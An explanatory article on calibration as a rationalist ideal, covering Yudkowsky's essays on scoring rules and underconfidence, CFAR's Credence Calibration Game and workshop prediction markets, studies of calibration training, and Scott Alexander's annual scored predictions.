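# Being well-calibrated as a rationalist ideal on LessWrong and in CFAR training

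## What being well-calibrated means and why rationalists value it

A person is well-calibrated if the things they call 70% likely turn out true about 70% of the time, the things they call 90% likely about 90% of the time, and so on. Psychologists and statisticians have long studied this property. It has also become a personal ideal among rationalists, the loose community of people who gathered around the website LessWrong to improve their reasoning. Members practise calibration, publish their scores and judge one another by it.

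Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, founded LessWrong in March 2009. He filled it at first with his posts from Overcoming Bias, an earlier group blog, according to the EA Forum's *LessWrong* page. His essays from 2006 to 2009, known as the Sequences, became the community's founding texts and are listed on the Alignment Forum's *Original Sequences* page. Scott Alexander wrote regularly for LessWrong before starting his blog, Slate Star Codex, around 2013. He grades his predictions every year. A writer at the economics blog Econlib (2017) thought this habit showed a rationality that "does approach the divine".

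The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning in person. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, according to CFAR's *Mission* page. CFAR ran about 60 four-and-a-half-day workshops before stopping in early 2020. It resumed them in 2025 and announced another for autumn 2026.

A credence is how strongly someone believes a statement, given as a percentage. Calibration is how closely a person's stated credences match how often the statements turn out true, measured over many statements. A single prediction can't show calibration, because events with a 70% chance should still fail to happen three times in ten. People are overconfident if they are right less often than their credences imply, and underconfident if they are right more often. Galef calls perfect calibration an abstract ideal that nobody reaches, but still considers it a useful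 benchmark.

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right, and it is easily confused with accuracy. The LessWrong wiki entry shows the difference with two imaginary people who each choose between two options. One is right 60% of the time, little better than chance, but is perfectly calibrated because they are 60% confident in each choice. The other knows more and is right 90% of the time, but is 99% confident. They are not perfectly calibrated, because they expect one mistake in a hundred choices and make ten.

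### A percentage as a claim about frequency

The reasoning behind the ideal is older than LessWrong. In *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005), Yudkowsky writes that someone who is "98% certain" that canola oil contains more omega-3 fat than olive oil usually means that they feel almost sure. He wants the number to mean that the speaker could answer a hundred independent questions of equal difficulty and be wrong about twice, which another person could check. If a person's "90% sure" answers are right only seven times in ten, that person is poorly calibrated, even if they sincerely felt that sure. People can also be too cautious: someone who says 98% a thousand times and is wrong only five times should have been saying 99.5%.

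On this reading, being well-calibrated at credences near 100% requires making very few mistakes over many statements. In *Infinite Certainty*, a Sequences post from 2008, Yudkowsky writes that 99.99% confidence means making 10,000 independent statements with about one mistake. He allows that "2 + 2 = 4" might deserve that much confidence but doubts that "53 is a prime number" does, because he would expect to be wrong more than once over 10,000 comparable claims. At 99.9999%, the standard is about one mistake in a million statements, which would take about a year to say at 16 hours a day.

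Alexander made the same argument on Slate Star Codex against readers who put the chance of human-level AI this century at one in a million. He calculated that a million such predictions would fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace*, with at most one error allowed. He contrasted this with experiments using true-or-false trivia, in which people who claimed 99% confidence were wrong about 20% of the time and people who claimed one-in-a-million certainty were wrong about 5% of the time. Extreme confidence can still be reasonable. People can be that sure a given lottery ticket will lose because they know roughly how many tickets there are. Such confidence becomes a problem when a person has no such model, or has one but forgets to ask how likely it is to be wrong.

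The definition is hard to apply to a one-off question, because the speaker has to imagine a hundred others of equal difficulty. In practice, people avoid this problem by pooling all the claims they made with the same credence, whatever the subject, and counting how many turned out to be true.

### Scoring a stated credence

Paying people for accurate probabilities can reward them for overstating their confidence. Yudkowsky shows this with a game in which a light flashes red, blue or green. The player divides a dollar of play money among the colours and receives, in real money, the amount they bet on the colour that came up. Suppose red comes up six times in ten, and blue and green twice each. A player who bets in those proportions earns 60 cents six times in ten and 20 cents the rest of the time, an average of 44 cents. A player who puts the whole dollar on red averages 60 cents. So when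 the payout is proportional to the bet, someone who believes red has a 60% chance does best by claiming 100%.

A proper scoring rule awards points so that a person expects the most points by stating their true credence. For a bet on which of two colours a light will show, one such rule pays the player a dollar minus the square of the gap between 1 and their bet on the winning colour. If the first colour comes up with frequency *f* and the player bets *p* on it, the expected payment is *f*(1 − (1 − *p*)²) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*²), which is highest exactly when *p* equals *f*. With three or more colours, the squared gaps on the losing colours must also count for the rule to be proper. Forecasters use the same squared gap as a penalty, called the Brier score.

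Yudkowsky sets the squared-error rule aside because he also wants the total score to be the same whether one treats two events as two predictions or as one. Suppose a player gives green a 60% chance on the first flash, and gives blue a 25% chance on the second if green came first. Together, these give the sequence green-then-blue a chance of 0.60 × 0.25, or 15%. Since the probabilities are multiplied but the scores are added, the rule needs a function that turns multiplication into addition. The logarithm does this: log 0.60 + log 0.25 = log 0.15. The resulting rule is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what actually happened.

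With logarithms to base 2, the units are bits. A person who gave 50% to what happened scores −1 bit, and one who gave it 25% scores −2. The best possible score is zero, for giving it 100%. The log score is proper too. Someone who believes a statement at 60% expects −0.97 bits if they say 60%, −1 if they say 50%, and −1.42 if they say 90%. Anyone who gives no chance at all to something that then happens scores minus infinity, which is the mathematical basis for Yudkowsky's distrust of complete certainty. The squared-error rule gives people just as good a reason to state their true credence, so the case for the logarithm depends on how much one cares about the scores adding up.

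### Calibration and discrimination

A person can be perfectly calibrated on yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin for each answer and giving it a 50% probability. Yudkowsky raises this himself and responds with an example of ten questions. Someone who knows nothing about the subject gives 50% to "yes" and 50% to "no" on each question. Exactly ten of those twenty statements are true whatever the answers are, so the person is perfectly calibrated. A second person tries to work out the answers, gives 90% to each one they favour, and gets eight right. The second person is overconfident, but gave a higher probability to the full set of correct answers than the first did.

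| Credence in each favoured answer | Favoured answers right | Probability given to the full set of correct answers | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | any number | 1/1024, about 0.001 | −10.0 |
| 90% | 8 of 10 | 0.9⁸ × 0.1², about 0.004 | −7.9 |
| 80% | 8 of 10 | 0.8⁸ × 0.2², about 0.007 | −7.2 |
| 99% | 8 of 10 | 0.99⁸ × 0.01², about 0.0001 | −13.4 |

Unlike the coin-flipper, the second person has discrimination, the ability to give higher credences to what turns out true than to what turns out false. In this example, that knowledge would have improved the score by 2.8 bits at the warranted 80% confidence, but saying 90% lost about 0.6 of them. Calibration is therefore only one part of a good score, and here the smaller part, though its effect can be larger. In the last row, which extends Yudkowsky's example, the same eight answers are correct but the confidence is 99%, and the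 score is worse than the coin-flipper's.

Calibration is also the easier of the two abilities to correct. If a person says "million-to-one" about a hundred answers and 90 are right, changing every "million-to-one" to "nine-to-one" makes the calibration perfect, even though the person has learned nothing about the subject. Relabelling cannot raise the number of right answers to 95, which takes evidence and the skill to use it. Yudkowsky quotes the psychologist J. F. Yates and colleagues making the same point. The correction requires a record of past answers, and it works only if the person's habits stay the same afterwards.

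Yudkowsky calls saying 50% to everything "the cheater's way out", and he wants to be rid of the stereotype that a rational person modestly confesses ignorance. Under a proper scoring rule, people do best by admitting ignorance where they are ignorant and stating confidence where they have grounds for it.

### What calibration is good for

LessWrong's entry gives several reasons to value calibration, even though relabelling can fix it and the coin-flipper has it without effort. The first is that it helps with bets and decisions. Suppose the person who says 90% and is right 80% of the time is offered bets that pay $10 when they are right and cost $50 when they are wrong. They expect to gain $4 a bet on average, but they actually lose $2. They know the subject fairly well and lose money only because they put the wrong label on their confidence. The entry also mentions that calibration helps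 people choose what to find out, because knowing which of their beliefs are shaky shows them where more checking would be useful.

Rationalists also value calibration because a listener who can take "90%" at face value can act on it without repeating the research. According to LessWrong, the listener must know that the speaker is well-calibrated, which partly explains the community's taste for public scoring and why ways of faking a record matter. Yudkowsky points out that a listener who knows someone's habits can hear "90%" and mentally adjust it to 80%. This weakens the argument slightly, because the listener strictly needs only a steady, known relation between the speaker's stated confidence and their results, though good calibration makes the adjustment unnecessary.

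Yudkowsky writes that the log score "rewards honesty", meaning that a player has nothing to gain by reporting a credence other than their own. Honesty in this sense is a narrower virtue than calibration, because a sincere person can report exactly what they believe and still be wrong twice as often as they expect.

Alexander adds a political reason to value calibration. He argues on Slate Star Codex that few people would burn heretics if they thought there was a 5% chance that the heretic was right. He also found overconfidence among LessWrong readers. Of about 1,400 respondents to a LessWrong survey, about 80 were at least 99.9% certain that intelligent aliens exist elsewhere in the galaxy, and about 170 were equally certain that they do not. At least 80 readers of a site devoted to the subject were therefore almost certain and wrong, although this is not a proper test of anyone's calibration,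 because everyone who gives the same answer to a single question is right or wrong together.

### Humility, precision and the fear of overconfidence

Yudkowsky's *Twelve Virtues of Rationality* (2006), a short creed-like essay, does not use the word "calibration", but two of its virtues are related to it. The eighth, humility, means taking specific actions in anticipation of one's own errors. Yudkowsky says that people who confess their fallibility and then do nothing about it are boasting of their modesty. The tenth, precision, favours an estimate of 40 to 50 over one of 1 to 100 when the answer is 42, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration. But precision also requires that each piece of evidence shift a belief by exactly the right amount, and this connects it to calibration. The 2005 essay explains that people who start with well-calibrated credences and revise them by the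 rules of probability end with well-calibrated credences. For example, someone who thinks two theories equally likely, and then sees a result ten times as likely under one of them, should move to 91% confidence in that theory, and over many such cases will be right ten times in eleven.

People who have read a lot about overconfidence may well overcorrect and become underconfident. Yudkowsky's *The Sin of Underconfidence* (April 2009) calls underconfidence the third besetting sin of rationalists. People who know they have a bias seldom know how large it is, so they keep correcting and cannot tell when they have overshot. The error is also comfortable, because modesty looks better than pride. Yudkowsky uses confidence in a broad sense that includes belief in one's own abilities, and his evidence is mostly personal. As a child practising for a maths test, he scored lower on each attempt, then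 discovered that he had been pencilling in correct answers and erasing them.

LessWrong's *Underconfidence* entry defines underconfidence as being more uncertain than one's evidence and prior beliefs justify. For Yudkowsky, the harm is that people pass up opportunities. He calls it a "stopping mistake" because a person who never tries does not gain the experience that would correct the error. A record of predictions will not reveal the problem, since it leaves out the things someone was too timid to attempt.

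Yudkowsky advises people to stop arguing with themselves about how good they are and to test it on tasks they could really fail. He also suggests asking whether any habit of doubt makes them stronger or weaker. For his own next test, he planned to debate a formidable Christian debater in public without preparing. Several commenters objected that a debate measures showmanship more than reasoning, and that other people would also be harmed to some extent if he lost. The objection is fair, but it applies less to credences, which a person can test in private with almost no risk. Galef gives readers forty trivia questions for testing theirs, and CFAR turned the same exercise into a computer game, the Credence Calibration Game.

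## Practising calibration with the Credence Calibration Game and CFAR's exercises

Andrew Critch, Alexei Andreev and Zachary Alethia made the Credence Calibration Game in spring 2012 as a project for CFAR. CFAR used it in workshops, and the physicist Saul Perlmutter and two colleagues used it in a course called "Sense, Sensibility, and Science". In *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*, Critch calls it a crude version of the idea. The game is meant to help players practise expressing how sure they feel as a number and, over time, learn to bring those numbers closer to how often they are right.

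### How the game scores an answer

Each round presents a question with two answers, such as which of two people was richer. The player picks one and states a credence in it, from 50% to 99%. The scale starts at 50% because anyone less sure than that should pick the other answer. The game then shows the points for that answer and whether the player is overconfident or underconfident at each credence. The last row of the table gives the average result for someone who is right 70% of the time.

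| Credence stated | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points if right | 0 | +26 | +49 | +68 | +85 | +99 |
| Points if wrong | 0 | −32 | −74 | −132 | −232 | −564 |
| Average points if right 70% of the time | 0 | +9 | +12 | +8 | −10 | −100 |

A player who gives the true answer a probability of *p* scores 100 × log₂(2*p*) points. An answer given at 80% scores 100 × log₂(1.6) ≈ 68 if it is right. If it is wrong, the player gave the true answer only 20%, so the score is 100 × log₂(0.4) ≈ −132. The formula adds one bit to the log score, so that a 50% guess earns zero instead of −1 bit, and multiplies the result by 100. Critch reads the points as hundredths of a bit of information, measuring how much the answer would help or mislead a listener who started at 50%.

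Someone who is right 70% of the time scores best by saying 70%. If they say 60% or 80%, they score three or four points less per question on average. If they say 90%, they lose points overall, even though they know something about the subject.

A simpler rule would reward players for always saying 99%, much as Yudkowsky's game with the coloured light rewarded betting everything on red. If a right answer earned 10 points at 60%, 20 at 70% and so on up to 49 at 99%, and a wrong answer lost the same amount, a player who was right 70% of the time would average 8 points by saying 70% and almost 20 by saying 99%. Doubling the penalties doesn't fix this. Critch writes that players would then do best by being "very slightly dishonest", but that understates the problem, because anyone with more than a two-thirds chance of being right would still score best by saying 99%, and anyone with less by saying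 50%. Critch also decided against squared error, because it would do too little to discourage a credence of 99.999%.

### Why the questions are hard

The designers generated questions from lists, such as the world's richest people and their wealth. If they had written each question by hand, they might have made some tricky, and players would have started guessing the designers' intentions. When a question asks which of two people is richer, the designers also tell players that both are in the top ten. Otherwise, a player who had heard of only one of them might be 90% sure that person was richer.

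They chose two-choice questions over true-or-false ones for a similar reason. Most random statements about the world are false, so a quiz in which half are true could teach players to believe statements too readily. With two options, it is natural for players to start at 50% and move only when they remember something relevant.

Many players feel they have no idea about some topics, often sport, and want to answer 50% every time. Critch wants them to try anyway, because knowledge of geography or history can sometimes get them to 60% or 70%. One player complained that questions about the order of a top-ten list were so hard that it was difficult to learn which ones were easier. Another replied that players need questions they are only 60% sure of to practise using that credence.

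### Prediction markets at the workshops

CFAR also ran prediction markets at its 2012 workshops, in which participants took turns betting on the same statement. The organisers set an opening probability, and anyone could move it. Each move scored 100 × log₂(new probability / previous probability), using the probabilities given to the correct answer, so people gained points by moving the probability towards the truth.

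Suppose a market opens at 50%, A moves it to 80%, and B moves it back to 60%. If the event happens, A gains 68 points and B loses 42, for a total of +26. If it doesn't, A loses 132 and B gains 100, for a total of −32. One person who answered 60% in the Credence Calibration Game would get the same totals, so the group's score depends only on the accuracy of its final number.

Players soon saw how to cheat. The top scorer won a prize, a book in one case, and the others lost only points, so one person could push the probability to an absurd value, let a friend correct it, and share the prize. Another participant noticed that two people who honestly disagreed could keep alternating bets, each expecting to gain from every bet. An instructor replied that the staff would count only the final bets if they suspected this. The person who ran the markets threatened to glare at anyone who abused them.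 One workshop seems to have had a second prize, drawn at random with better odds for higher scorers, which gave people a small reason not to lose heavily.

By 2016 the rules dealt with both problems. In *Bay Area II*, Aslanides describes a week-long CFAR workshop for about 30 AI researchers in Oakland, where nobody could bet twice in a row or keep alternating with one other person. Many of the statements were about the participants, such as whether a randomly chosen person would willingly do something when asked. Aslanides also proves that the scoring rewards honesty. If a person's true credence is *a* and they bet *b*, the rate at which their expected score changes with *b* is proportional to (*a* − *b*)/(*b*(1 − *b*)), which is zero only when *b* equals *a*, whatever the previous bet was. The proof assumes that the bet doesn't affect the event, which is doubtful for some other statements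 they used, about how the market itself would turn out.

Participants also played Bid/At, a game that Aslanides had heard was popular at the trading firm Jane Street. Players buy and sell contracts that pay out some unknown quantity. Good estimates help, but players profit most by hiding their estimates, so the game doesn't train them to report their credences honestly.

### How much of CFAR's teaching was about calibration

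Calibration seems to have been a small part of what CFAR taught, at least by 2021. Sabien's *Participant Handbook* (2021) lists 13 core classes, including Trigger-Action Planning, Goal Factoring and Double Crux, and 13 shorter ones. None has calibration in its name. The handbook does grade CFAR's confidence in each technique, but it uses five verbal categories, from "preliminary/tentative" to "established and confirmed", rather than percentages. Sabien warns that the number of pages on a topic does not show its importance, and that the handbook may leave out activities outside classes. These could easily include the markets, which ran throughout the week in 2016.

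Leah, who worked as a CFAR instructor for a year around 2013, describes a larger role for the games, saying they helped participants learn when a risk was worth taking, such as an attempt with little to lose and a one-in-ten chance of success. When Leah asked how well this description of the early teaching fitted CFAR's current work, CFAR replied "5 out of 10 maybe" and said there was now more emphasis on being receptive to the world and attending to one's own taste.

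### The LessWrong survey of 2014

LessWrong's yearly survey gives some evidence of how well calibrated the community was. In *2014 Survey Results*, Scott Alexander and Ozy reported on 1,503 readers. The survey asked ten factual questions and how sure readers were of each answer. The post described readers as "horrendously underconfident" on the easy questions and just as overconfident on the hard ones. When asked to name the best-selling computer game, readers who were 50% sure were right 13% of the time, and those who were 100% sure were right 44% of the time. Long-standing members did no better than newcomers. The post called this a neglect of "the very basics of rationality", because even a little training could make people very well calibrated.

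A commenter then reanalysed the answers of 1,141 people, taking all ten questions together. On average, they expected to get 4.79 right and got 4.40, so they were overconfident by about four percentage points. The commenter thought this was less than published studies usually find. Because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, the commenter also checked how closely accuracy rose with credence. Accuracy rose by 9.1 percentage points for every 10-point rise in credence, a slope of 0.91. Perfect calibration would give a slope of 1. The 91 people who had attended a CFAR workshop had a slope of 0.96 and were overconfident by only 1.5 percentage points.

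These figures are weak evidence that CFAR's training works. People chose whether to attend, and readers with high test scores were also overconfident by only 0.15 questions. The commenter did not test whether the differences in slope could be due to chance, and another reader objected that fitting a straight line was the wrong method for answers that are either right or wrong. With ten questions, one unusual question could account for a gap as small as the CFAR group's.

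### Why sorting questions by difficulty is misleading

The two analyses disagree mainly because the harsher one looked at each question separately, after it was known how many people had got it right. Another commenter explained the problem with a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Someone who always guesses heads with 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if the flips that landed heads are called "easy" and the rest "hard", this person looks underconfident on the easy flips, which they always get right, and overconfident on the hard ones, which they always get wrong. Asking a thousand people the same question doesn't help if most of them make the same guess. Avoiding the problem requires sorting the questions by how difficult they look beforehand, or not sorting them at all.

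Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, shows that the same thing happens when a whole test turns out easier or harder than expected. He simulates a woman who knows exactly how biased each coin is and guesses how it will land. She is perfectly calibrated over all the tests, but her average confidence is 72.7% on tests where she gets 60% right and 77% on tests where she gets 90% right. She does badly on some tests partly because the coins are less predictable, which she can see, and partly because of bad luck, which she can't foresee. She therefore looks overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones without having made any mistake.

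Dorst then asked 200 Americans which of two large US cities had more people.

| Questions | Average confidence | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (more than 75% of answers right) | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| Hard (less than 75% right) | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |

Dorst's simulation of a perfectly rational person produced a similar pattern, but in real people accuracy rose less steeply with confidence. He concludes that they were not perfectly rational, but were closer to it than a simple comparison of confidence with accuracy suggests. The same may be true of the LessWrong readers on the computer-game question, since only 7% of them got it right.

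### Does training improve calibration?

The survey's claim that people can learn calibration quickly had some support. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes a short online course by the consultancy Hubbard Decision Research. Two participants began "grossly overconfident" and were perfectly calibrated on the last set of questions. The firm's founder, Doug Hubbard, reports that 80% of more than 1,000 trainees reached ideal calibration on trivia within hours. He also compared 16 trained analysts with 16 untrained clients on 20 predictions about the computer industry, and only the clients were very overconfident. But Hubbard sells the training, and he did not randomly assign people to the two groups.

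Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and wanted its staff to have this skill. He had practised with an online calibration game, and Open Philanthropy paid for a more extensive one, which it later released free to the public as Calibrate Your Judgment. After complaints, Open Philanthropy removed hundreds of confusing or badly formed questions from the part in which users estimate ranges.

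In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested Hubbard's course on 70 Canadian analysts. The course takes three to four hours and combines repeated quizzes and feedback with two exercises. In one, trainees choose between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and spinning a wheel that gives them the same chance of winning $1,000 as their stated confidence. Trainees who prefer to bet on their answer should raise their confidence, and those who prefer the wheel should lower it. In the other, they assume that their answer is wrong and explain why.

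Before and after the course, the analysts answered questions about city populations. At first, the ranges they were 90% sure contained the true figure were much too narrow. After the course they did far better. But they were already underconfident on true-or-false questions, and the course made them more so. People who improved on one kind of question were no more likely to improve on the other.

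Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly taught people to be less confident, not to judge better how confident they should be. They note that its materials contain far more warnings about overconfidence than underconfidence. The study had no control group, so practice alone might explain some of the change, but practice would not easily explain why one result improved and the other got worse. The findings also support Yudkowsky's worry that people who learn about overconfidence will overcorrect.

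Other studies of feedback have had mixed results. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* describes an early experiment in which people who saw the answers to five questions were less overconfident on the next thirty. They got only about half of the first five right, so they mostly learned that they made mistakes. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that feedback on people's own performance reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. Teaching them about the subject improved discrimination but made them more overconfident.

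Two other studies found no benefit from feedback. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 34 doctors in training who received feedback were no better calibrated than 35 who did not, and they were more underconfident than the other group on the cases they got right. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, found no improvement even when people saw a score after every answer and learned at the end of each block of questions whether they were overconfident.

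Fang, Zhao and Cheng (2025), in *Credence Calibration Game?*, adapted Critch's game for four language models released in 2024. Each model played the game and then answered new questions with a summary of its results in the prompt. With Critch's scoring, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in all eight combinations of model and test, in the best case from 17.6 to 8.9 percentage points. Accuracy fell slightly in six of the eight. A version with equal rewards and penalties also narrowed the gap every time, although its scoring favours always claiming 99% confidence. This suggests that telling the models "You are currently overconfident" mattered more than the scoring rule.

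### Does practice carry over to other subjects?

Critch hoped that the game would help people with more than trivia, because a person relies on the same inner signs of confidence whatever the subject. For example, a player might find that their 70% answers are right 80% of the time when they feel nervous, but only 40% of the time when they feel relaxed. He considered adding buttons for players to record their feelings, and invited social scientists to test whether the practice carried over to other subjects.

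Studies of other kinds of training differ on how well calibration carries over to new tasks. Welsh and Begg, in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, found that general training worked on general questions but carried over only slightly to petroleum engineering. They argue that people did not recognise that the skill applied there. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, one group practised a visual task for eight sessions with feedback on their calibration, while a control group got feedback only on accuracy. The first group's confidence came to match their accuracy more closely, and there was evidence of the same improvement on a memory test they had not practised.

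Two studies tested whether training improves real forecasts. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football. Less than half an hour of general training modestly improved their calibration and Brier scores, but the researchers matched similar students to compare them, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested training of under an hour in four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than a control group's. But the training also covered using base rates and combining evidence, and the Brier score reflects discrimination as well as calibration, so it is unclear how much of the gain came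 from better calibration.

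## Scoring a year of predictions: Scott Alexander's method and results

Scott Alexander tests his calibration on real events instead of trivia. Starting with 2014, he published a list of predictions early each year, usually about a hundred, and scored them when the year ended. In *Mantic Monday*, a 2021 post on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex, he explained that he wanted to learn how well he could tell how much he knew, and wasn't trying to be an expert on the topics.

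### How the scoring works

Alexander first writes statements that he can check at the end of the year, such as "Dow is above 25,000". Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* gives the example of asking whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on a given date, which anyone can check, instead of whether Congress will do a good job. He then gives each statement a credence. According to his written rules for 2019, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019) reproduces, he tries not to research the questions or look at prediction markets first.

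At the end of the year, he judges each statement as of 31 December. He throws out any that were too confusing to judge or that depended on a condition that was never met. In 2020 he threw out at least eight of 100. He then turns every credence below 50% into a prediction of the opposite. For example, a 40% chance that the Starship rocket reaches orbit becomes a 60% chance that it does not. Finally, he sorts the predictions into bins by credence and compares each bin's credence with the share of its predictions that came true. Reversing the low credences doesn't change what he claimed, but it halves the number of bins and puts more predictions in each.

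Readers have to take some of Alexander's results on trust. He judges his own predictions, and he hides many of them because they concern his friends or private life. He can also influence some of the outcomes, such as his weight or how often he meditates.

### The results from 2014 to 2021

The table shows how many predictions came true in each bin in three of the years.

| Credence | 2016 | 2020 | 2021 | Three years together |
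|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 13 | 17 of 35 (49%) |
| 60% | 12 of 21 | 8 of 16 | 11 of 22 | 31 of 59 (53%) |
| 70% | 13 of 16 | 15 of 21 | 20 of 26 | 48 of 63 (76%) |
| 80% | 13 of 16 | 14 of 22 | 20 of 23 | 47 of 61 (77%) |
| 90% | 16 of 17 | 16 of 19 | 10 of 11 | 42 of 47 (89%) |
| 95% and 99% | 12 of 12 | no count given | 8 of 8 | – |

After scoring 2016, Alexander thought he was probably a little underconfident at middling credences, because 2014 and 2015 had looked similar. In a post reproduced by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018), he explained that for 2018 he had dropped predictions he repeated every year at the same probability, such as a 99% chance of no coup in the United States, and had tried to choose new, uncertain questions. He was 4% underconfident in 2019 and about 10% overconfident in 2020, the first year he was overconfident in almost every bin.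 Astral Codex Ten's *Grading My 2021 Predictions* reports slight underconfidence again, except at 60%. He saw no consistent pattern in the 2021 errors and decided not to change much in response.

Bins have drawbacks when there are so few predictions. In *Prediction Calibration*, squirrelinhell (2017) pointed out that they force a forecaster to use round numbers, and that a graph gives a bin of three predictions the same prominence as a bin of twenty. The blogger proposed keeping two running totals instead. Each success at credence *p* adds 1/*p* to the first, and each failure adds 1/(1 − *p*) to the second. If the credences are right, every prediction adds 1 to each total on average, so the two should stay close together. This works with any credence, but one failure at 99% adds 100 to the second total, so a single surprise can dominate the totals in a short record.

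### How much of the 2020 result could be chance

In Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions*, Alexander called the year's results bad, though not a complete disaster. He made 78 predictions at confidence levels from 60% to 90%. With perfect calibration, about 59 would be expected to come true (0.6 × 16 + 0.7 × 21 + 0.8 × 22 + 0.9 × 19), but 53 did.

Whether six too few is a lot depends on how much the total would vary by luck. A prediction made at credence *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and variances add up if the events are independent. Here they add up to about 13.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.7, so Alexander was 1.6 standard deviations below the expected number. A perfectly calibrated person would do at least that badly in about one year in fifteen, so the result is only weak evidence of overconfidence.

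One year's list is too short to show a moderate error. If someone's predictions came true five percentage points less often than their stated probabilities implied, the gap would reach two standard deviations only after about 280 predictions of this kind, which would take three and a half years at 78 a year.

But the events were not independent, so the true standard deviation was larger. Alexander traced most of his mistakes to two errors. He expected lockdowns to end much sooner than they did, and he did not foresee his dispute with the New York Times, which led him to take Slate Star Codex offline in June 2020 because the newspaper planned to print his full name. Each error affected several predictions. His predictions that he would be back at his workplace (90%) and be able to restart his regular Dungeons & Dragons game (95%) both depended on the lockdown. He also needed a blog to run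 another reader survey (90%) and get more visits than the year before (70%).

Suppose ten of the 80% predictions had depended on the same event, so that they all came true or all failed. The expected number of successes among them would still be eight, but the actual number would be either ten or zero. That alone would raise the standard deviation for the 78 predictions from 3.7 to 5.3, making a shortfall of six unremarkable.

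Correlation between predictions makes a single year's results, good or bad, weaker evidence about calibration. It does not excuse the original credences, and Alexander accepts that a calibrated person should allow for shocks that upset many predictions at once.

### The dispute over 50% predictions

Every year Alexander's readers argue about whether his 50% predictions mean anything. Above 50%, his method counts the outcome he thought more likely. At 50% he thought neither outcome more likely, so the result depends on how he worded the prediction. In 2015 all three of his 50% predictions failed, including one that oil would end the year above $60 a barrel. If he had written that oil would not end the year above $60, the belief would have been the same, but the prediction would have been right. A reader of Astral Codex Ten made the same objection, that yes-or-no predictions have no built-in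 direction.

In his post on the 2019 results, reproduced by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020), Alexander accepted the objection but asked people not to complain, because he was "genuinely 50-50 unsure" of some things. Suggestions from readers include flipping a coin to decide the wording and counting each statement together with its opposite. The second method would always make exactly half the statements true, so the 50% bin would not measure his calibration.

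Another suggestion is to word each 50% prediction as the more specific claim, such as that a named candidate will win a ten-way race. If such claims came true only 10% of the time, the forecaster would learn that they were too quick to believe specific stories. But this method needs a rule for deciding which claim is more specific, and for many questions there is none. The wording doesn't affect the log score or the Brier score, because a 50% prediction earns the same score whichever way it turns out.

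Alexander was overconfident in 2020 with or without the 50% bin, but part of his "about 10%" estimate comes from that bin, which he agrees is meaningless. Across all the bins with published counts, his average credence was 73% and 63% of the predictions came true, a gap of ten percentage points. Without the 50% bin, the figures are 76% and 68%, a gap of just under eight points. He also did badly at 95%, but he gave no count for that bin. The list had only five predictions at 5% or 95%, and if two of those failed, the gap without the 50% bin would be about nine points.

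### Normal years and strange years

Alexander also wondered whether the strangeness of 2020 partly excused his results after all. If most years are normal, a few are very strange, and nobody can tell in advance which kind is coming, a forecaster who is calibrated in the long run has to allow for strange years every time. That forecaster will look slightly underconfident in normal years and very overconfident in strange ones. This reasoning is sound, and it resembles Dorst's simulation, in which a perfectly calibrated woman looked overconfident on tests that turned out to be hard.

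Alexander's figures fit it only loosely. If he were 4% underconfident in normal years and 10% overconfident in strange ones, the errors would average out if two years in seven were strange. He called 2020 the strangest of the seven years he had scored so far. If only one year in seven is that strange, he should be less than 2% underconfident in the others for the errors to average out.

A forecaster could also misuse the argument by calling any bad year strange after seeing the results. Adding up many years without sorting them into normal and strange would check for this, and Alexander asked readers to remind him to do it. The three years in the table contain 230 predictions in the bins from 60% to 90%. With perfect calibration, about 171 would be expected to come true, and 168 did. The difference is well within chance, even though one of the years was 2020. The 60% bin was the weakest,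 with 53% of its 59 predictions coming true, but that could also be luck.

### The five-year predictions of 2018

By early 2018 Alexander thought the yearly lists were nearing the limit of their usefulness. In *Five More Years* (2018) he explained that little changes in a year, and that most of what does change is hard to turn into a checkable statement. He therefore made predictions for the next five years, to be graded on 15 February 2023. These were a harder test because he could not do well just by predicting no change.

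In a thread on the discussion site The Motte, also titled *Five More Years*, a reader credited Alexander with correctly predicting that the Democrats would win the presidency in 2020 (60%) and that Britain would leave the EU (95%). The reader thought he had been too optimistic about technology, including self-driving cars. He had also given a 70% chance that at least one US state would approve single-payer health care, and none did.

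His worst miss was a 1% chance that the Supreme Court would substantially overturn Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights. The court overturned it in 2022. Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Roe vs. Wade* quotes his explanation that Republicans gained two more justices, who were willing to break with precedent and did so quickly. Each of these may have seemed unlikely, and multiplying their chances as if they were independent could give 1%. That number is too low because a court with more conservative justices is also more likely to break with precedent.

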